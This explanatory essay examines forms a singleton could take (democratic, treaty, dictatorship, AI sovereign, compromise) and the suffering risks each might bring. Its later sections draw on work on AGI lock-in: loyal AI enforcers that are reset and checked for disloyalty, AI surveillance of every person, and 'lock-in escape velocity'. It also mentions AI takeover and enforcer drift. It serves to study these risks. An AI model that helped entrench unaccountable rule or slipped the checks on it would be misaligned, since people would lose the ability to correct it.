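# Forms a singleton could take and the suffering each might cause

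## What is a singleton, and what is a suffering risk?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its rule. None has ever existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense, and people who study the long-term future use it to consider what would happen if one such agency ruled all of humanity. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. The two ideas are connected because an agency that controls a whole civilisation also controls how that civilisation treats every being in it that can suffer. The agency could be an elected parliament, a dictator or a machine, and each might use that control very differently.

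### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency two powers. It can prevent threats, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. A government that taxed the whole planet but might lose a civil war would lack this power. The agency can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory, which an unbeatable military alliance with no say over who owns what could not do.

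Because of the first power, whether something is a singleton depends on who else is near enough to affect it. A government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach, since it could not rule out that they would one day outgrow or attack it. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton just because settlers on another planet broke away. Conversely, the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

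The definition doesn't specify what form the agency takes. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. A superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) would also qualify, as long as no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a human mind that has been "uploaded", or copied onto a computer, and then enhanced until it is superintelligent and dominates the world.

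His two remaining examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. In the other, a single self-enforcing moral code spreads everywhere. Followers must favour one another, so once enough people live by the code and can monitor each other well enough, it is in everyone else's interest to join. If the code is also prescriptive enough to steer world society towards common goals, the result is a singleton. Both examples use the word "agency" very loosely. An earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), required at least some mechanism or decision procedure for solving internal coordination problems. A population that shared its values but had no way to settle a new dispute would presumably fail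 that test.

A singleton does not have to be oppressive, or even noticeable. It could contain many independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does now, and its inhabitants could set its aims through elected representatives. A superintelligent machine might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and remain almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would resemble a large, rigid human bureaucracy prone to micro-management. Several years earlier, Bostrom (1998) wrote in a mailing-list message that the concept implies no unity of mind and leaves open which goals the singleton pursues. He thought one possible goal was to let humans and their successors live as they please without coercion. But a singleton could also pursue bad goals, because having the two powers does not make it kind.

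### What a singleton could do, and whether one will form

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. Arms races are a familiar example. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled another, a race to colonise space in which competing colonists use up the resources of the cosmos in their hurry to claim them. Bostrom sees a singleton as the way to avoid this. A singleton set up early enough might also keep one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else.

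Bostrom's most distinctive argument concerns evolution driven more by economic competition than by biology. Suppose that uploaded minds can copy themselves, so that their population doubles within days, and that those which work without pause out-earn those which keep time for friendship, art or play. The second kind will dwindle. A single country could protect them with taxes and subsidies, but this would lower its productivity, and rival powers without such a policy would overtake it, so selection would continue between states. Only an order without external competitors could keep the policy indefinitely, so Bostrom concludes that long-term control of evolution requires a singleton. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition won't drive out what people value, not that it will.

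Despite these advantages, a singleton carries one large danger. If it goes bad, it takes the whole civilisation with it, rather than just part of the world as a bad state would, and no rivals or foreign examples remain to correct it. Some singletons would also add costly layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one might itself be disastrous if a single nation tried to impose it by force on other powerful nations.

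Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he judged it "more likely true than not", for several reasons. People have organised on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and if this trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make central control easier. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) could give one agency a large enough lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow, either gradually as coordination problems become more pressing or suddenly after a catastrophe. He regards the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government,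 and each followed a world war.

The historical trend is probably the weakest of these reasons. Every earlier step up in scale left several units competing at the new level, so the last step, from a few powers to one, has no precedent. The argument from a decisive lead has held up better. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grows into a de facto world government if AI progress accelerates sharply enough. It also lists much less dramatic possibilities, including one in which competitors soon catch up. Bostrom mentions that wide use of cryptography may hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, and that people may resist a singleton if the risks of creating one outweigh the benefits. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online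 essay, argues that decentralised futures deserve more attention than they get, without claiming that they are likelier or better. A reader can reasonably regard the hypothesis as open and still want to know which singletons would be worse than others.

### Three kinds of suffering risk

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, counts a risk as an s-risk only if it would bring about severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude more than current suffering. Factory farming meets neither threshold, although the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. An s-risk also need not make the whole future bad. Daniel imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and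 three quarters full of happiness. In that universe an s-risk has been realized, whether or not the happiness outweighs the suffering.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In factory farming, for example, producers want cheap meat, the cheapest method makes animals miserable, and those responsible either do not care or will not pay for an alternative. A future economy that ran on digital workers capable of suffering could cause suffering in the same way, at a far greater scale.

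Agential suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, as when a ruler has members of a hated religion tortured. The motive can be hatred or sadism, but an agent might also cause harm to punish a real or imagined wrong, or threaten it to make an opponent yield. An agent who makes such a threat may take no satisfaction in the suffering.

Natural suffering occurs without any powerful agent's involvement. Wild animals go hungry, fall ill and are killed by predators, and if such life were common on many planets, the total suffering could be astronomical. If human settlers carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental, because people would have caused it. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others, partly because no available evidence suggests that the universe is full of suffering animals. A singleton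 could still matter, because it could choose whether to intervene. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a spacefaring civilisation might not help such animals because it was indifferent, had other priorities or feared making things worse.

Comparing the first two kinds, Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what should worry us. His example is a first generation of sentient AI systems that cannot communicate in language, so their makers cause them to suffer without noticing. He seems right about how often each kind arises, since far more agents are careless than cruel. It is less clear that he is right about severity, because someone who aims at suffering can look for ways to intensify it, while a careless producer has no reason to.

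### Why scale depends on technology

An Earthbound singleton with today's technology could cause terrible suffering, but it would struggle to reach the scale of an s-risk because it would have too few victims. Two technologies would remove that limit. Space settlement would provide vastly more matter and energy than Earth does. Digital minds, which run on computers and may be able to suffer, would let a civilisation use those resources to support far larger populations than biology allows.

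The essay *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* points out that human bodies need food, medical care and years of upbringing, so the same resources could support many more digital minds than biological ones. It adds that widely scattered interstellar settlers would probably be digital, because transporting living bodies is an unnecessary burden. Software can be copied quickly, and electronic circuits run much faster than neurons. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, raises the possibility that one digital mind could experience many lifetimes in a few hours. *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, reports his estimate that the resources of reachable space could support at least about 10⁸⁵ computational operations, the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. If one in a trillion of those lives were miserable, there would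 be 10⁴⁶ miserable lives. At that scale, even a rare mistake or a minor cruelty could amount to an s-risk.

All of this assumes that digital minds can suffer, and nobody knows whether they can. Daniel holds that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle, but the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the position philosophically controversial. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman claim only that some digital minds might be sentient. The uncertainty is dangerous because a ruler who wrongly concluded that digital minds feel nothing would have no reason to spare them.

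The Center on Long-Term Risk names two reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future around goals other than suffering. The second reason applies mainly to agential s-risks, since incidental ones arise when agents pursue other goals. Baumann presents his scenarios as informed guesses and expects that they may make up only a small fraction of the s-risks that could occur.

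### Five forms

Singletons differ most in who makes the final decisions and whether anyone can take that power away. In a democratic world government, people elect their rulers and can vote them out. Under a global treaty regime, states continue to exist, but agreements bind all of them on some matters, with enough verification and enforcement to make them comply. Such a regime is a singleton only if it covers enough matters to have both of the powers Bostrom describes. Under a dictatorship, one person decides and nobody can remove him.

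An AI sovereign is an AI system that holds supreme power and acts on its own goals, unlike a machine that serves a parliament or a dictator. A compromise singleton has goals set by bargaining among holders of different values. Bostrom describes how something like it might arise out of war. Coalitions compete for the allegiance of the uncommitted, everyone who joins makes a verifiable and permanent commitment, perhaps with the help of mind-scanning, and the winning alliance then enforces basic laws for all its members. His self-enforcing moral code resembles a treaty regime without states. If everyone fully converged on the same values, no bargain would be needed.

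An actual world order could mix these forms. Great powers might agree on a treaty that governs weapons and space, hand its enforcement to a machine, and leave each member to run its own territory as a democracy or a tyranny. Different bodies would then have final authority over war and over the treatment of digital minds.

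## Why would the form of a singleton affect how much suffering it causes?

Two singletons with the same technology could treat the same beings very differently, because their rulers might answer to different people, keep power for different lengths of time, and find it easy or nearly impossible to undo a mistake. Accountability, stability and self-correction are therefore the properties to compare. They vary independently, so a dictator who answers to nobody can still end a policy overnight, and an elected parliament can get stuck with one that most of its members regret.

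### Accountability to whom?

Accountability is the extent to which rulers must answer to others who can sanction or replace them. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an electorate or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) adds that people must generally accept both the standards used to judge the actor and the forum's right to apply them, so it does not count force as accountability. In the old European balance of power, states restrained one another by threatening war, but none had a duty to answer to the rest. A singleton has no rival to restrain it this way, but its rulers could still answer to a court or an electorate.

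Grant and Keohane contrast accountability, which works after the fact, with checks and balances, which prevent an action unless several institutions agree to it. Impeaching an American president is a form of accountability, while the president's veto over laws is a check. The prospect of punishment can deter abuse, but a forum that reviews the government every few years might be of little use to digital minds if they can live through many lifetimes in a few hours. A check that stopped a cruel programme before it ran would help them more than a trial afterwards.

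Theorists disagree about whom rulers should answer to. On what Grant and Keohane call the participation model, rulers answer to the people their decisions affect. On the delegation model, they answer to whoever gave them their power. These groups can be very different, as they are at the World Bank. States created the bank and fund it, and Grant and Keohane observe that senior officials who badly antagonise the US government, such as the bank's former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. Poor people in borrowing countries live with the effects of the bank's loans but cannot dismiss its officials. The difference is easy to miss in national elections, because voters both give a government its power and live under its laws.

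Both models leave out many of the beings who could suffer under a singleton. Farm animals take no part in decisions and have no power to delegate. The Sentience Institute estimates, with significant uncertainty, that 74 per cent of land livestock live on factory farms, or around 23 billion animals at any given time, as cited in Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* UN figures in Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* show that the number of land animals people kill for meat has risen for sixty years. During those decades Spain, Portugal and much of Latin America and Eastern Europe became democracies, and their elections did not stop the rise. Digital minds without a vote would be in the same position as farm animals.

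Such beings need somebody else to act for them. Grant and Keohane mention the International Criminal Court as an accountability mechanism that involves no participation. A similar court could punish an official for torturing digital minds even if no digital mind had a vote. It would need laws that protect digital minds, judges who believe these minds can suffer, and independence from the officials on trial. Independence is especially hard to secure in a singleton, because the agency at the top can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy. A court that could remove the rulers would have to be part of that agency, just as courts are part of the government in a state that separates its powers.

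### Stability of what?

A regime can survive while its values and policies change. *Singleton*, an online essay on the risks and benefits of one-world government, proposes learning from past regimes but excluding popular revolutions, on the grounds that a global tyranny with good surveillance should be able to withstand them. That leaves changes from within, such as those in the Soviet Union and China, which both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, although the same parties stayed in power. Britain moved from partial towards full democracy during the nineteenth century without a revolution. The essay also cites changes for the worse, including the Fascist and Nazi takeovers.

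Conversely, a harmful practice can outlast many governments. A country might vote out its rulers every four years for a century and keep its factory farms throughout, so the changes of government would make no difference to its chickens. The amount of suffering depends on how long the harmful practice lasts, and the lifespan of the regime is only indirect evidence of that.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

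Even a well-meaning order will probably do some grave wrong without knowing it. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives two arguments that present-day Western societies are doing so. First, almost every earlier society had terrible moral blind spots while thinking well of itself. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Second, a society can go wrong in many separate ways. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of being right on each of 15 independent moral questions should be only about 46 per cent sure of being right on all of them (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). If this reasoning holds for a singleton, good intentions at its founding are not enough, and much depends on what happens once someone discovers the error.

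Williams divides the remedy into recognising a wrong and then implementing a change. Between these steps there has to be a decision to make the change, and that can fail to happen even when the wrong is recognised and the change could be implemented.

Noticing avoidable suffering takes knowledge from more than one person. In Williams's example, a philosopher knows that people ought to protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that spare them. The dolphins benefit only when somebody combines these facts and the conclusion reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them. The problem would be harder with digital minds, because nobody yet knows which physical facts would settle whether they suffer. A government that controlled all research on that question, or that profited from digital minds' labour, could easily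 keep it from coming up.

A ruler may recognize a wrong and still not correct it. Williams observes that a despotic government whose only aim is to stay in power cannot restructure society after a moral discovery. An overly rigid constitution can also prevent such changes. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which the states did not ratify. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it.

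Acting on a decision costs money. Williams points out that if Americans decided to give up meat, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs and farmers would have to plant different crops. A poor society might be unable to bear the disruption. A singleton whose whole economy ran on suffering digital workers could likewise be unable to stop using them, however rich it was, unless it had kept some other way of getting the work done.

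Williams prefers flexibility, which speeds recovery from bad policies but also makes good ones easier to abandon. He only partly addresses this drawback. He grants that some extreme measures taken for the sake of progress might need reversing, but sunset clauses also apply to good laws. If a world government protected digital minds by a statute that lapsed every twenty years, a single hostile majority could end that protection by declining to renew it.

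### Outside correction

Bostrom lists several ways other societies can limit the damage a bad state does today. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, technologies from abroad may filter in, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. A singleton lacks this outside correction because no one outside it is capable of providing it.

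The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that outside forces explain much of how totalitarian regimes have ended. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his view that they fell either to foreign armies, as in the Second World War, or through succession, when a new leader relaxed the system after the old one died or stepped down. Khrushchev's de-Stalinisation is the standard example of succession. Caplan believes that news of freer societies persuaded these new leaders to relax the system. In a post for Econlib (2005), he explained that totalitarian rulers cannot simply shut such news out, because a regime with free rivals falls dangerously behind unless it exposes its future leaders to the outside world, and the exposure undermines their faith in the system. He concluded that movement towards world government is the great political danger.

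The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts more weight on emigration. One voter has almost no chance of changing an election result, but a person who moves abroad gets a different government, and so has good reason to learn about the alternatives. According to the essay, the example of the West played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged Latin America to follow. The effect of example in these cases is hard to separate from the effects of debt, war or an ageing leadership, so they are better evidence that example matters than of how much it matters.

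These cases also all had human victims. Hens cannot emigrate, and mistreating them does not put a state at a disadvantage to its rivals. It may even let the state undersell them. Outside correction therefore works best against cruelty that weakens a state or that victims can flee, such as political terror. It may do nothing about incidental suffering in an efficient industry, and competition can even spread the practices that cause it. So a world under a singleton would lose much more protection against a murderous dictator than against profitable neglect.

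Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might make up for the lack of independent rivals by deliberately maintaining an "internal ecology of different societies", so that regions could try different policies and learn from one another. The Cato Institute concedes that a world government could widen the choice of where to live by removing national barriers to migration, but it doubts that regional autonomy would last. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time despite their federal constitutions, and have repeatedly used crises as an excuse to take more. A singleton that turned bad could also abolish the diversity intended to correct it, whereas independent rivals would not need its permission to exist. Even a good singleton would have to limit what regions could try, because a region free to adopt any policy could adopt a cruel one.

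### Four risk factors

Baumann lists four conditions that make s-risks more likely or worse in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. The simplest is advanced technology, above all space colonisation and the ability to run digital minds. The second is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, which can arise when the relevant people are unaware of the danger, do not care about it, or skimp on safety because of competition. The third is inadequate security and law enforcement, since some people will always want to harm others and somebody has to stop them. The last is polarisation, where factions hold sharply different values and do not understand one another's views. Strong factions may then disregard other people's moral concerns, and their conflicts may escalate.

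Baumann suggests that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that does well in some respects can partly make up for failing in others. For example, if hardly anyone cared about suffering but the political system gave every value system a fair hearing, the few who did care might obtain cheap safeguards. Enforcing a few basic rules against deliberate harm might prevent the worst outcomes even in a world that was polarised and indifferent to suffering. Baumann calls his estimate a guess, and he has no data to support it. If he is right, a single reform could do more good than its share of the problem would suggest.

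Baumann remarks in a footnote that a singleton, such as a unified AGI, might make the security factor irrelevant. That factor concerns a world of many actors with different goals, some of whom nobody can police. He worries especially about a future in which defence is much easier than attack, because each power could then do whatever it likes within its own territory without being deterred. A singleton has no such independent territories, and it would also relieve the pressure that rivals put on one another to skimp on safety. But with no rivals, nobody could police the singleton itself, and perfect security would protect a ruler who wanted to cause harm. Baumann adds that the competing agents who came before a singleton will have shaped it, so it might inherit their hatreds or their carelessness.

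The singleton's form affects the remaining factors. Accountability mostly affects indifference and polarisation. Rulers who must answer to people who care about suffering have a reason to prevent it, and they find it harder to crush a faction if they must answer to several. Self-correction mostly affects unawareness, because a singleton that looks for its own mistakes is more likely to find an s-risk in time. Baumann stresses that some s-risks may need action long before anyone suffers, so a singleton that corrects only visible harms could still act too late.

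A singleton's stability also affects the technology factor. Baumann argues that the order in which inventions arrive matters little for s-risks, because the long period after every possible technology exists matters much more. A singleton that delayed a dangerous technology by fifty years would therefore achieve little, and only a lasting ban would help. Enforcing such a ban would require a stable singleton, whose other policies might also last, including harmful ones.

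### A two-state model

A small calculation makes the relation between stability and recovery easier to see. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from evidence. Suppose that a world order is always either acceptable or cruel. In each year, an acceptable order turns cruel with probability a, and a cruel order recovers with probability c. Over a very long period the order must enter cruelty about as often as it leaves it, so a times the share of time it spends acceptable equals c times the share it spends cruel. From this it follows that

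share of time spent cruel = a / (a + c).

If a is 0.001 and c is 0.02, an acceptable period lasts 1,000 years on average and a cruel one lasts 50. The order is then cruel about 5 per cent of the time (0.001 / 0.021).

Losing outside correction would lower c. If c fell to 0.002, cruel periods would last 500 years on average and take up a third of all time, even if the yearly chance of turning cruel stayed the same. If c were zero, a cruel period would never end, and an order that began acceptable would have about a 63 per cent chance of being cruel after 1,000 years and 95 per cent after 3,000. The Cato Institute does a similar calculation for a democratic world government with a 1 per cent yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship. The risk over a century is 63 per cent, but the Institute gives it as 37 per cent, which is the chance that the democracy survives.

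The model also helps clarify what is wrong with what Bostrom calls putting all the eggs in one basket. If there were 200 states of equal size, each with the original two rates, on average about ten would be cruel at any moment. A singleton with those rates would make the whole world cruel for about 5 per cent of the time. The expected amount of cruelty is the same, so concentration by itself only makes the outcome more variable. Expected cruelty would be higher under the singleton if the 200 states had been helping one another recover and the singleton had no one to help it.

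If both rates fell a thousandfold, perhaps because surveillance and similar technologies prevented every kind of political change, the formula would still give 5 per cent, but the order would take tens of thousands of years to approach that figure. After the first 1,000 years, an order that began acceptable would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being cruel, and one that began cruel would have about a 98 per cent chance of still being cruel, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on the starting state. Stability therefore helps only if the order is good, and it is the worst of the three properties for a bad order to have.

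A better design would lower a without lowering c. A constitution might, for instance, entrench a ban on torture and leave nearly everything else easy to amend. But its drafters would have to know which rules deserve entrenching, and they could be wrong. The Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified, would have entrenched protection for slavery.

The model's most serious omission is severity. An order that is cruel 5 per cent of the time does ten times as much harm as one that is cruel half the time if its cruelty causes a hundred times as much suffering. A government might also be "acceptable" to its citizens while billions of other beings suffered as a side effect of its economy. If those beings suffered one unit a year in acceptable times and everyone together suffered ten units a year in cruel times, an order that was cruel 5 per cent of the time would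 still cause most of its suffering in acceptable times.

The formula also gives a cruel century on Earth the same weight as one after space settlement, which would have far more victims. In reality, the two rates would also change over time. A tyranny might be fragile at first and grow more secure with age, or the death of its founder might briefly make recovery much more likely.

Recovery may also be least likely where it matters most. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an online essay, argues that people in a terrible future would probably lack the ability or motivation to reflect and coordinate, because otherwise their world would not have become so terrible. This is a reply to the claim that humanity should survive because it could always choose to end its existence later if the future turned out terribly. The same reasoning applies to ordinary reform. If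 c falls as cruelty becomes more extreme, the worst orders would also tend to last longest, and an average recovery rate taken from milder tyrannies would understate how dangerous the worst orders are.

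## Could any of these orders last indefinitely?

Rulers have tried to make their orders permanent before. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) mentions the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of all Egyptian gods but one and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people pulled down many of the monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A singleton could last much longer only if it were not subject to the causes that ended earlier regimes.

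### How regimes have ended

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, catalogued more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states, colonies and other polities between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the formal and informal rules by which leaders gain and keep power, so a coup by one junta against another can end a regime, but an ordinary election defeat does not. Regimes most often ended through coups or changes guided by their own rulers. They broke down more often in poor countries, when economies were growing slowly or shrinking, and under governments that were partly democratic and partly autocratic. About a fifth of existing regimes broke down in 1848, compared with between 1 and 5 per cent a year from 1880 to the First World War.

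Foreign armies ended some regimes, as the Spanish and their native allies ended the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. A singleton would have no foreign enemies on Earth, so it would face only internal threats: revolt, succession and changing beliefs.

A revolt can succeed because the army or police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat loyal defenders. A leader's natural death appears to be the rarest way for a regime to end in the catalogue of Djuve and colleagues, but it can change what a regime does without ending it, as happened after Stalin and Mao. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most dictators lose power for some other reason first. In a singleton that had already dealt with coups and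 invasions, the leader's death would be one of the few dangers left, so preventing it would matter much more.

Beliefs can drift even under a secure government, because each generation differs from the one before and new technologies favour new ideas. Farming led people to live close together in large groups, which encouraged hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press later helped Protestantism spread.

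Rulers also make mistakes. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by those in power could explain at most about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers blundered while trying to prevent democracy. A singleton that made fewer blunders would therefore lose one of the main ways autocracies have become freer.

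### Storing a goal without loss

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to remove these internal causes. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but their argument doesn't require superintelligence. They claim that people could use such AI to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

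Writing is a poor way for an institution to record the values it wants to keep. Nobody can work out what biblical writers would have thought about dilemmas that modern technology created, because they wrote down too little. A stored mind would hold far more, so the institution could keep an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases, and ask it for a ruling whenever a new dilemma arose.

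The record also has to survive physical damage. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at the next check. With three copies the majority is wrong about 1 time in 3,400, and with five about 1 time in 100,000. Rewriting the damaged copies after each check stops errors from piling up. The same method can protect computation, with several machines performing each step and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed for each operation then grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so squaring the number of operations only doubles the hardware needed for each one.

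These calculations hold only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies across the Earth and eventually across other planets. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Machines that enforce it

Somebody must also act on the stored values. Human officials have ambitions of their own, so Finnveden and colleagues would replace them with AI systems built to share the institution's goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem would be easier for an institution that already dominated the world, because it could make do with human-level systems and ban any rivals to them. It could then use slow and expensive methods, such as studying every part of a system's internal workings before trusting it.

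Even a loyal system might change as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could periodically restore its machines to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give each the facts in a different order, and let them argue. Agreement would suggest that the ruling followed from the original values rather than from how the facts were presented. Other systems could supervise machines that needed long experience to do their jobs, testing them in simulated crises and inspecting their reasoning for signs of disloyalty.

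Sometimes the fresh copies might keep disagreeing, or loyal systems might reliably turn against the institution's principles after considering a new argument. A sufficiently cautious institution could then settle for a safe but inferior decision and keep its systems from encountering that argument again. It could go further and stop all philosophical enquiry, or even all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do this. Such a policy would be disastrous for a singleton that was causing suffering without realising it, because the forbidden argument might be the one that revealed the mistake.

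The enforcers might also suffer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constant resetting and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They add that it may be possible to design systems that these procedures would not harm. If it is not, an order with a vast number of enforcers could cause incidental suffering on a huge scale just by keeping itself stable, whatever its goal.

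### Preventing revolt

Loyal machines would remove the most common way for a revolt to succeed, since no general could change sides. The machines could also run the power stations and factories, so a general strike would achieve nothing. To stop the remaining rebels, the institution could assign each person an AI system to watch them.

Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person watched, which no government could have paid for its whole population. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would be about $2,400 a year after twenty years, and a world with advanced AI might be far richer. The estimate covers only hardware and assumes the software already exists.

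Such close surveillance might be unnecessary. An institution with overwhelming military power may only need to keep others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It could let people say what they liked, since their opinions would not threaten it. People under a cruel singleton might then be free to protest for a million years without changing anything.

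Natural disasters pose little danger to an order of this kind. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, which machines with nuclear power don't need. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, but not for a billion years or more, which leaves plenty of time to settle other solar systems.

### What is feasible and what is likely

Nearly all of these arguments concern what somebody could build if they tried. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are less certain about the argument for keeping AI systems loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a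 society could stay stable for a trillion years.

They say much less about whether anyone will do it. They suggest that some people besides tyrants will want to. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individuals, and almost everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. The main obstacle they see is getting powerful groups to agree. They also argue more generally that if a civilisation has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

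Which permanent order the world settles into then matters more than when. Suppose each year a world still open to change has a probability g of settling permanently into a good order and b of settling permanently into a cruel one. Its chance of ending up cruel is b / (g + b). If g is 0.005 and b is 0.001, that chance is one in six. Halving both numbers doubles the expected wait but leaves the chance at one in six, so slowing everything down helps only if people use the extra time to lower b relative to g.

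The philosopher William MacAskill comes closer to a forecast in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Roughly, he thinks events in the next few decades will settle much of how good or bad the distant future is. In Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he writes that he is "not very confident" the particular events that would do this will occur, but he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in AI) begins within ten years at more than one in three.

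MacAskill describes several mechanisms besides the AI-enforced constitution that could make an order last. Rulers might live forever, as uploaded minds or through medicine. People might become able to edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could make his faith unshakeable. Once a civilisation had invented everything it could, no new technology would upset the balance of power. And if defending a star system turns out to be much easier than attacking one, whoever settles a system first could keep it. Easy defence would also preserve a world of many independent powers, so it does not specifically favour a singleton.

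The design of new minds is probably the mechanism with the most worrying implications for suffering. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then rule subjects who sincerely approved of him, with no need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, if a generation that cared little about animals or digital minds passed on that indifference exactly, its descendants might never produce the reformers who might have objected.

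Bryan Caplan, in another post for Econlib (2008), gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He called this a guess, and it covers only one kind of bad order. 80,000 Hours considers it "a tall order" for a regime to eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change all at once.

### Lock-in escape velocity

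A regime might be able to secure permanent rule in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. In that time they find ways to secure another twenty, and during those twenty they secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back. The leaders would not need to plan for permanent rule at the start, and they could pass the point of no return before the technology for permanent rule exists.

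Whether the regime can last forever depends on how its risk of falling changes. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each period, even though each period is twice as long as the one before. It has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or about ten million years, but it will fall eventually. If the chance of falling also halves each period, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. The difference hardly matters to its victims, since ten million years is long enough for suffering on almost any scale.

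Control can become deeper as well as last longer. A group might begin by protecting only its own position and later use that position to make particular laws permanent. MacAskill expects this because keeping power helps people promote whatever they value, and giving it up risks letting in someone worse.

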